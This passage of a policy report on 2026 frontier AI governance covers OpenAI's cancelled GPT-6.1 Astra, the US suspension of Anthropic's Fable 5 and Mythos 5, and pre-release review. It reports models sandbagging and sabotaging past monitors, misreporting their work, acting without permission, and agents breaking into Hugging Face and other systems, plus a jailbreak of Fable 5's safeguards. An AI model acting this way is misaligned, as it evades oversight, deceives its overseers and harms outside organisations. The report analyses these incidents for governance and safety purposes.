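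Some of the evidence was less reassuring. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. A different reviewer might reasonably have wanted better monitoring before releasing a model at the Critical level, but OpenAI did not need outside approval.

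On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. The new model was better at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview carried by Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up whenever a task became difficult.

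The cancellation is better evidence of restraint than a statement of principle would be, since OpenAI gave up a product it had nearly finished. The news also broke the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new models. Still, OpenAI had some commercial reason to cancel, because customers don't want a model that misreports its own work. The loss was also limited. OpenAI had added two other models the week before, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company would reuse the cancelled model's base for later ones. A harder test of a company's restraint would be a dangerous model that customers badly wanted and a rival was about to match.

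### The weakened promise to pause

Anthropic's old promise was meant for that situation. A company that has promised in advance to stop finds it harder to justify a release to itself once money is at stake. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 because it feared that less careful rivals would not stop. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic still writes that the situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

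Someone who worked on the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving his personal views. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. By his account, the company broke no promise, but this means the promise was much weaker than many readers thought, because it could lapse under the competitive pressure it was supposed to withstand.

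Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay do not cover the danger that led it to withhold Mythos Preview. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. It withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, for which the policy has no threshold. On 2 April, five days before announcing the model, Anthropic had made clear in version 3.1 of the policy that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate, and it was using that freedom when it withheld Mythos Preview.

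The commitments also depend on how far ahead Anthropic is and how well its competitors protect their own models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge either. A public body with access to every leading developer could judge both, and tell each developer whether the others were holding back. That would make a conditional promise easier to keep, even if the body had no power to block a release.

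### Harm before release

Jain said OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The most serious known incidents of 2026 happened before any model met that bar.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face while working on a hacking test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

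MacRumors (2026) noted that Anthropic had found similar behaviour by Claude. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. OpenAI later disclosed more cases. Engadget's list includes attempts on websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a break-in at Australia's public health insurance system.

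A government that examined models only before public release would have missed much of this. Mint reported that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, a release review might have examined the wrong version, because OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, the model was more dangerous during testing than when customers used it.

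After the breach, OpenAI also built a new test in which a model could either do a very hard assigned task or try to compromise the security systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the systems in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the results may reveal little about future failures.

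AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) had argued a year earlier that governments should pay more attention to internal models. Developers commonly use a model for months before releasing it, and the better models become at research, the more reason a company has to keep the best ones for itself. An unreleased model can also be stolen. The article cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level five is meant to withstand the world's most skilled attackers, and notes that Google had described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with level two. It proposes that companies tell the government about their most capable internal models and that CAISI test models earlier. It adds that defenders can use the period before release to repair software. Anthropic used Mythos Preview in much this way.

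In April, Just Security proposed a narrower role for regulators. They would step in only when a developer seeks to make a model broadly available, to avoid interfering with training, testing and refinement. This is practical because an official asked to approve the first test would have few results to go on, since developers run tests to learn what a model can do. A review law could even lead to more hazardous tests, because companies would need to run them to comply.

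The July breach is a strong reason to regulate the conditions under which companies run dangerous experiments, though it does not show that officials should approve every experiment. Such rules could require isolated computers, constant monitoring and prompt reports to the government and to anyone harmed. After the breach OpenAI adopted stricter isolation and wider monitoring, and began requiring models to pass a check of their behaviour before its own staff could use them. OpenAI considered these measures workable, so a law requiring similar ones of every developer would be hard to dismiss as impractical.

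OpenAI's experience also shows why it matters who enforces the rules. The company paused some training for two weeks after the breach, then introduced new requirements and restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. In late September it stopped training its most capable models again, after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, OpenAI considered this incident separate from the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. The second incident did much less harm than the first, and stopping was a responsible reaction. But OpenAI alone had decided that its new protections were good enough to resume training.

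Anthropic's policy gives outsiders some information about internal models, though it can arrive late. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage by the model or from the automation of research than any model it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic's staff could therefore use such a model for a month, or longer if the determination itself takes time, before outsiders can object. The requirement does not cover the risk of hacking by users.

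### What outsiders could require and check

Just Security noted that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview in April. By June, however, the US government had used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Engadget reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. He argued that the company should join the request if it meant what it said about slowing down. In both cases, officials tried to improvise a power to intervene after a dispute had begun, and a developer cannot plan around such attempts.

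When a company cooperated, outsiders could check more than they could require. UK AISI's tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was a real advance and showed its limits, which made Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the model credible. Testing the model could not establish whether a shortage of computing power had also played a part, as the White House's objection implied and Anthropic denied. Jain's description also does not show how much dishonesty OpenAI would have tolerated in GPT-6.1 Astra.

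About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its policy, but the reviewers look at procedure, not at whether the decisions were right. Some of what the public knows about compliance comes from the company's own admissions. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal. The admission is to its credit, but a company that wanted to hide a more serious lapse could have left it unreported.

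The public record also probably makes the companies look more careful than they are. A developer has good reason to announce that it has held back a dangerous model, but a release that was too risky looks like any other unless something goes wrong. Three decisions by two companies are too few to show how often private discretion fails, and they are a poor guide to what a developer with different leaders or less money would do. In April, Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large projects like Glasswing. On 6 October it opened a larger programme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into it. Security professionals can apply for each level, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

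## What happened when the US government stopped a release?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for all customers that evening. Herrera and Nolan (2026) wrote in *The week that changed AI* that this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

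Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). As with the later 5.2 pair, Fable 5 was the public version of a shared model, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Some press accounts confuse Mythos 5 with April's Claude Mythos Preview.

### From the launch to Amazon's warning

The government knew about the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that officials had heard about the release several times and had not objected. In Axios' *They screwed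 us* (2026), Anthropic claimed explicit approval. Neither Axios article cites a document recording that approval.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor before the June order. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House said it had threatened export controls over such a case about two weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a telecommunications company without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

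The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had raised it on a call about something else and that officials then sent him to Bessent. The sources also said he was worried about every developer's frontier models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a source who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

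### The order of 12 June

Senior officials met on Friday morning. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called the company at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in three calls with about half a dozen officials that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards.

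The two sides disagree about what happened on those calls. In NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, a senior White House official said export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because everyone describing the calls had a stake in them.

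The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Although the letter was formally a licensing rule, it had the effect of withdrawing a product that was already on sale.

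### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking only users outside the US. It also had to block foreign nationals inside the country, such as a French engineer in Chicago, and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, because an internet address or a payment card may show a customer's location but not their citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

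Even a passport check at login would have missed many users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build models into their own tools and automated agents. A request from an American company's software may come from a foreign employee or contractor who has no direct contact with Anthropic.

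Officials may have intended the shutdown. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official recounts that Amodei read the letter, realised the models would have to go offline, and phoned Lutnick, who said this was the goal. If so, the nationality rule was simply the legal tool available to officials. Lawyers dispute whether export law covers remote use of a model, and a customer has sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

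### Anthropic's evidence

On 12 June Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not explain the security concern. The demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find without a bypass.

By 30 June Anthropic had tested this more thoroughly. It reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. The first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the hacking ability that made Mythos unusual.

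Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the model had done what people defending software need it to do. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported that more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, though some of them may not have read Amazon's report.

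The comparison is good evidence that the particular outputs in Amazon's report added little danger, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have obtained from a model far better at hacking than the ones compared. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake.

### The government's account

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave the fullest on-the-record statement in July. Asked at a congressional hearing about Jassy's warning, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed the evaluation to CAISI, another part of the department, and confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. He said the law did not require them to.

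Lutnick's letter gave a different kind of reason, the risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Unnamed officials gave other explanations. One White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". Another official responded to Anthropic's comparison, telling Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous, even if nobody has yet used the gap to get anything unusual from the model.

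That concern is reasonable but does not explain the whole order. Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and relied mainly on a short list of permitted users. Suspicion about who was on that list would explain this better. Albergotti's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Sacks denied that the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon had played any part.

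The government did not publish the letter, and the public knows its contents mainly from reporters who saw copies. Their accounts do not include Amazon's full report or the results of the government's tests. It is also unclear what officials tested and when. Amazon's warning reached Bessent on Thursday and the order went out on Friday afternoon, so officials had about a day to evaluate the bypass. Kessler may have meant earlier work on the model as a whole, but then it is hard to see why officials let the launch go ahead on Tuesday.

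Four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick about these gaps on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), they asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had judged every developer's models by the same standard. They also asked who could decide to restore access, and on what criteria. In a letter on 3 August, nearly five weeks after the order ended, five senators were still asking for the standards and for a way for companies to rebut the government's evidence (U.S. Senate, 2026).

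### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks were deadlocked. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, and that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate and made it do more.

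Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than the other model, because officials could approve its users by name. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to organisations named in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that this covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

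| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Open to the public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | US organisations approved by the government |
| From 1 July | Open to the public, with a new filter | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The order was in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, until Anthropic restored it on 1 July. Counts that put the order at 19 days include both 12 and 30 June.

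The dispute was about one jailbreak, but Lutnick attached broader conditions to lifting the licence requirement. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 30 June that Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers and set aside computing power for government research.

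The government also kept a say over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials on restoring access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic trained it to recognise the technique described in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases. When that happens, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong".

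The classifier also blocks more harmless programming work. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and was more restricted in coding. The security gain is less clear, because blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had said could identify the same flaws and which can therefore do much of the same work. The change makes more sense as a precaution against what the technique might have led to next.

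### A quick withdrawal without rules

The shutdown came nine hours after the government's 1 p.m. call and less than five hours after the letter. A government can therefore rely partly on withdrawing a model after release, at least while the developer holds the weights and obeys. This weakens the case for making every model wait for a licence. However, the model had already been in public use for three days, and an attacker with a real universal jailbreak could have done a good deal of harm in that time.

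The case is also evidence against relying on pre-release tests. US and British government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards, but a cloud company's researchers found a way past them within three days of the launch. Any review system would need a way to receive and judge reports of such failures after release.

Nobody had settled in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that the standard officials applied to Fable 5 would halt almost all new releases if they applied it to everyone. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. The government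 might dispute that account, so someone independent would still need to apply the developers' scale.

Officials also had few legal options between persuasion and a worldwide licence requirement. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes matching the remedy to the problem, so that a narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and monitoring. For an acute threat, a new agency could hold a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order, with independent validation and written reasons due within 30 days. Fable 5 could have been offline just as long under such a law, but the government would have had to show its evidence to an independent reviewer, and the order would have lapsed if the government missed the deadline.

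In June, personal relations filled the gap. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be enough. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary review process. That threat may make developers more careful about security, but it also adds to the pressure Hurel described.

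The shutdown may also have made customers abroad trust US developers less. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, a manager at the software-security company Black Duck said security leaders worldwide were now wary of depending on AI services that could disappear from the market. The five senators feared that foreign customers would turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. Other news could have caused the rise, and their letter gives no figures for customers who switched.

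## How does the US government review models before release?

When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, other officials were already designing a way to examine models before release. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it on 5 June. The order gave officials 60 days to draft a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models early. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders have to judge the system from the order, press reports and how they handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

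### The text of the order

Some officials had considered a stricter system. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting AI models "just like an FDA drug", which a company cannot sell until regulators approve it. Trump then pulled a draft order in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in the race with China, according to Just Security. The draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that the final version cut this to 30 days, after industry representatives argued that the longer period would delay their products.

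Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency first develop classified benchmarks to measure how well AI models can hack. They also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models reach it. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

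Under the order, the 30 days come before the model goes to its first outside partners, which may be weeks before public release. Press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. A developer that released a model directly to the public, without going to partners first, would have no clear date to count back from. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could give officials two days and still comply with the order.

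The order covers only part of what makes a system high-impact. Because the benchmarks measure hacking, a model that could help design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The access period also depends on a planned release, so there is no release date to base it on if a developer intends to keep a model for internal use, as OpenAI did with many of the models involved in the summer's break-ins.

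It is also unclear who would examine a model once a developer grants access. The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing frontier models by agreement with developers, and gives its parent agency only a consultative role. In August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, so CAISI may still do much of the testing.

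The White House's claim that the system is voluntary rests mainly on section 3(c), under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause gives officials no new power to block a release, but it doesn't remove any they already had, and another clause preserves every agency's existing legal authority. Ten days later, the Commerce Department relied on export-control law to stop Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the June action a "stark contradiction" of the order. The action did fit poorly with the order's assurances, but the department did not need section 3 to take it.

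The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order, although it might have a claim under another law.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown of Anthropic's models. It showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and, at their request, started with a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post and wrote that the company was working with the government to release the models generally as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

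The request therefore delayed general access by at least 12 days. The framework was not due for another five weeks, so officials were not following a finished procedure. OpenAI has confirmed that the government asked for the delay. The evidence that the government gave its approval is weaker, because it comes from a press report, and neither OpenAI's announcement nor Altman's post describes a formal approval.

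Accounts also differ on how the partners were chosen. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the political-risk firm Stratfor, describes them as "vetted by the federal government". If OpenAI only sent officials a list, it still made the choice, whereas vetting implies that officials could reject a partner. The evidence of government selection is stronger for Anthropic's Mythos 5, because officials named the organisations that could use it after the shutdown.

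Helping to choose which partners get early access to a model is valuable even if the government never blocks a public release, because those partners can repair their systems or build products before anyone else. The order has no rules for settling disagreements about which partners to include. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything similar has happened, but the order would not require officials to disclose such a choice.

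### The framework that officials did not publish

The framework was due on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed it was final but gave no details of its contents. On 4 August officials briefed a handful of technology companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* cites unnamed people familiar with the meeting, who said officials told the companies that the government would not release the framework publicly. The White House did not answer Semafor's question about the reasons for that decision.

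Classification does not fully explain the secrecy, because the order requires the benchmarks to be classified but not the framework. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* (tportal), a Croatian news article, describes an Axios interview in which a White House official said the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. The official said only developers and researchers who needed the criteria and test methods would receive them.

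There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and some questions might help attackers. These reasons do not apply to how long a review lasts, what each side must do, or how a developer can challenge a finding.

Reports also conflict on who saw the text. According to tportal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor's sources said these companies and Meta had not seen the details when they arrived for the briefing. Both accounts could be true if the final version differed from the draft, or if officials had shown the companies only part of it.

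Smaller developers knew less about the framework. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published. Semafor reported that companies that had missed the briefing might not opt in to the review because they knew too little about it. If so, secrecy makes the review less useful, because officials would learn most about the developers they already knew.

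The order makes no exception for open-weight models, so any exemption would have to be in the unpublished framework. Such an exemption would leave out the only releases that nobody can withdraw. Without one, officials would have to adapt the procedure, because a developer that publishes a model's weights might not give selected partners access first.

### What developers and allies still do not know

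The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, but others with no stake in his argument had already raised some of the same gaps. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the order does not define "covered frontier model". In late July, Hess (2026) listed the review process among the unknowns in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

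A common way to decide which models to cover is to measure the computing power used in training, as President Biden's reporting rule did. A developer knows this number before training starts. But Tech Policy Press explains that developers can keep a training run just below the limit, that better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, and that cheap further training can change what a finished model can do. A test of hacking ability avoids these problems, but a developer learns only late in development whether its model is covered. The developer also has to know when a changed model, such as the newer version of Mythos Preview, needs a new test.

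Crossing the threshold means only that the government wants to see a model. The order does not set a level at which a model is too dangerous to release, or list the safeguards that would make a dangerous model acceptable. Officials also have no deadline for reaching a conclusion. If 30 days passed without an answer, a developer could release the model under the order, but it would not know whether officials objected.

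The order also provides no appeal. If taking part is optional, a developer that disagrees with the NSA can release its model anyway, so the lack of an appeal does little harm. But if a developer in practice needs the government's agreement, it has no one to ask to overrule a mistaken official.

The main uncertainty for US allies is whether their testers will keep their access to models. If the framework forbids developers to share a model abroad during the review, UK AISI would have to start testing later or rely on American results.

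### What happens to a company that declines?

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry" in a statement to The New York Times, reprinted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In this view, companies decide whether to take part and when to release their models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", meaning that developers need permission in practice even though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the same charge.

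The order sets no penalty for an American developer that builds a model crossing the NSA's threshold and releases it without showing it to officials. The release is legal unless officials find some other power to stop it. A licensing law would make it illegal to release such a model without their approval.

The developer would still have to consider what officials might do next. The critics' best evidence is Kessler's remark to Congress about his export-control office's "tools", in which he linked the voluntary review to export controls on the record. A developer could challenge an export order in court and perhaps win, but its model might be offline for weeks in the meantime.

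The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 is weaker evidence than critics suggest. Government testers had examined the model before release, so officials were not punishing the company for refusing a review, though the government and Anthropic disagree about how much it cooperated afterwards. The case may have frightened other developers into cooperating, but they also learned from it that cooperation does not protect a model from being withdrawn.

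Altman's post shows that OpenAI would have preferred an open launch of GPT-5.6 in June, but the company waited until officials were satisfied, much as it would have under a licence. Its cooperation doesn't by itself prove coercion, since it had worked with government testers for years and later delayed Astra on its own initiative. No American developer is known to have refused such a request from officials, so nobody can say whether they would carry out the threat.

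The pressure also depends on the company. A large developer with government contracts and customers around the world has much to lose from an export order. A small developer that has never seen the framework may not know that officials expect anything, and a Chinese company can ignore them. People worried about dangerous releases also have reason to dislike this arrangement. The Just Security commentary describing Hassett's proposal praises the benchmarks as a sturdy foundation for review but argues that the administration weakened it by refusing to make it binding. According to another Just Security article, a mandatory permit would have needed a statutory basis, which the order does not claim.

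### The September accord

The summer's break-ins drew attention to what models do inside companies. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding".

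Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for hacking and help with biological or chemical threats, and tries to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks whether those controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

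This covers training and internal use, which the June order barely addresses. But none of the four layers gives the government a say in whether a model is released. The accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is too weak.

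The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. *EUA*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

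These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. They will learn much less if the auditor's findings go only to the board. Anthropic already publishes some outside reviews of its risk reports, so the accord may change less there than at companies that have had less outside scrutiny.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a 120-day charter, which runs until about 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day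 clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action.

Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to develop a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Companies would know where to send reports such as Amazon's warning about Fable 5, and perhaps someone qualified would assess them before officials act. The system could also speed up warnings about attacks by a company's own models, although it would not have helped in July until OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

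The Force has no new law behind these demands. According to the White House, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). The Justice Department has since announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and act as the main contact with Clayton's group (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). Both agencies can pursue a company that has broken an existing law, but a company that warns late about a dangerous model may not have broken one.

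The president's science advisers are also to write a report for the Force on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability". The report could address dangers that the June order's hacking benchmarks miss, but it would not require anyone to test for them. By the time the Force's 120 days run out, Democrats will control both houses of Congress, where several bills would write parts of the review into law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming Democratic leaders have promised to investigate AI companies.

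## Does the US government have the legal power to block a release?

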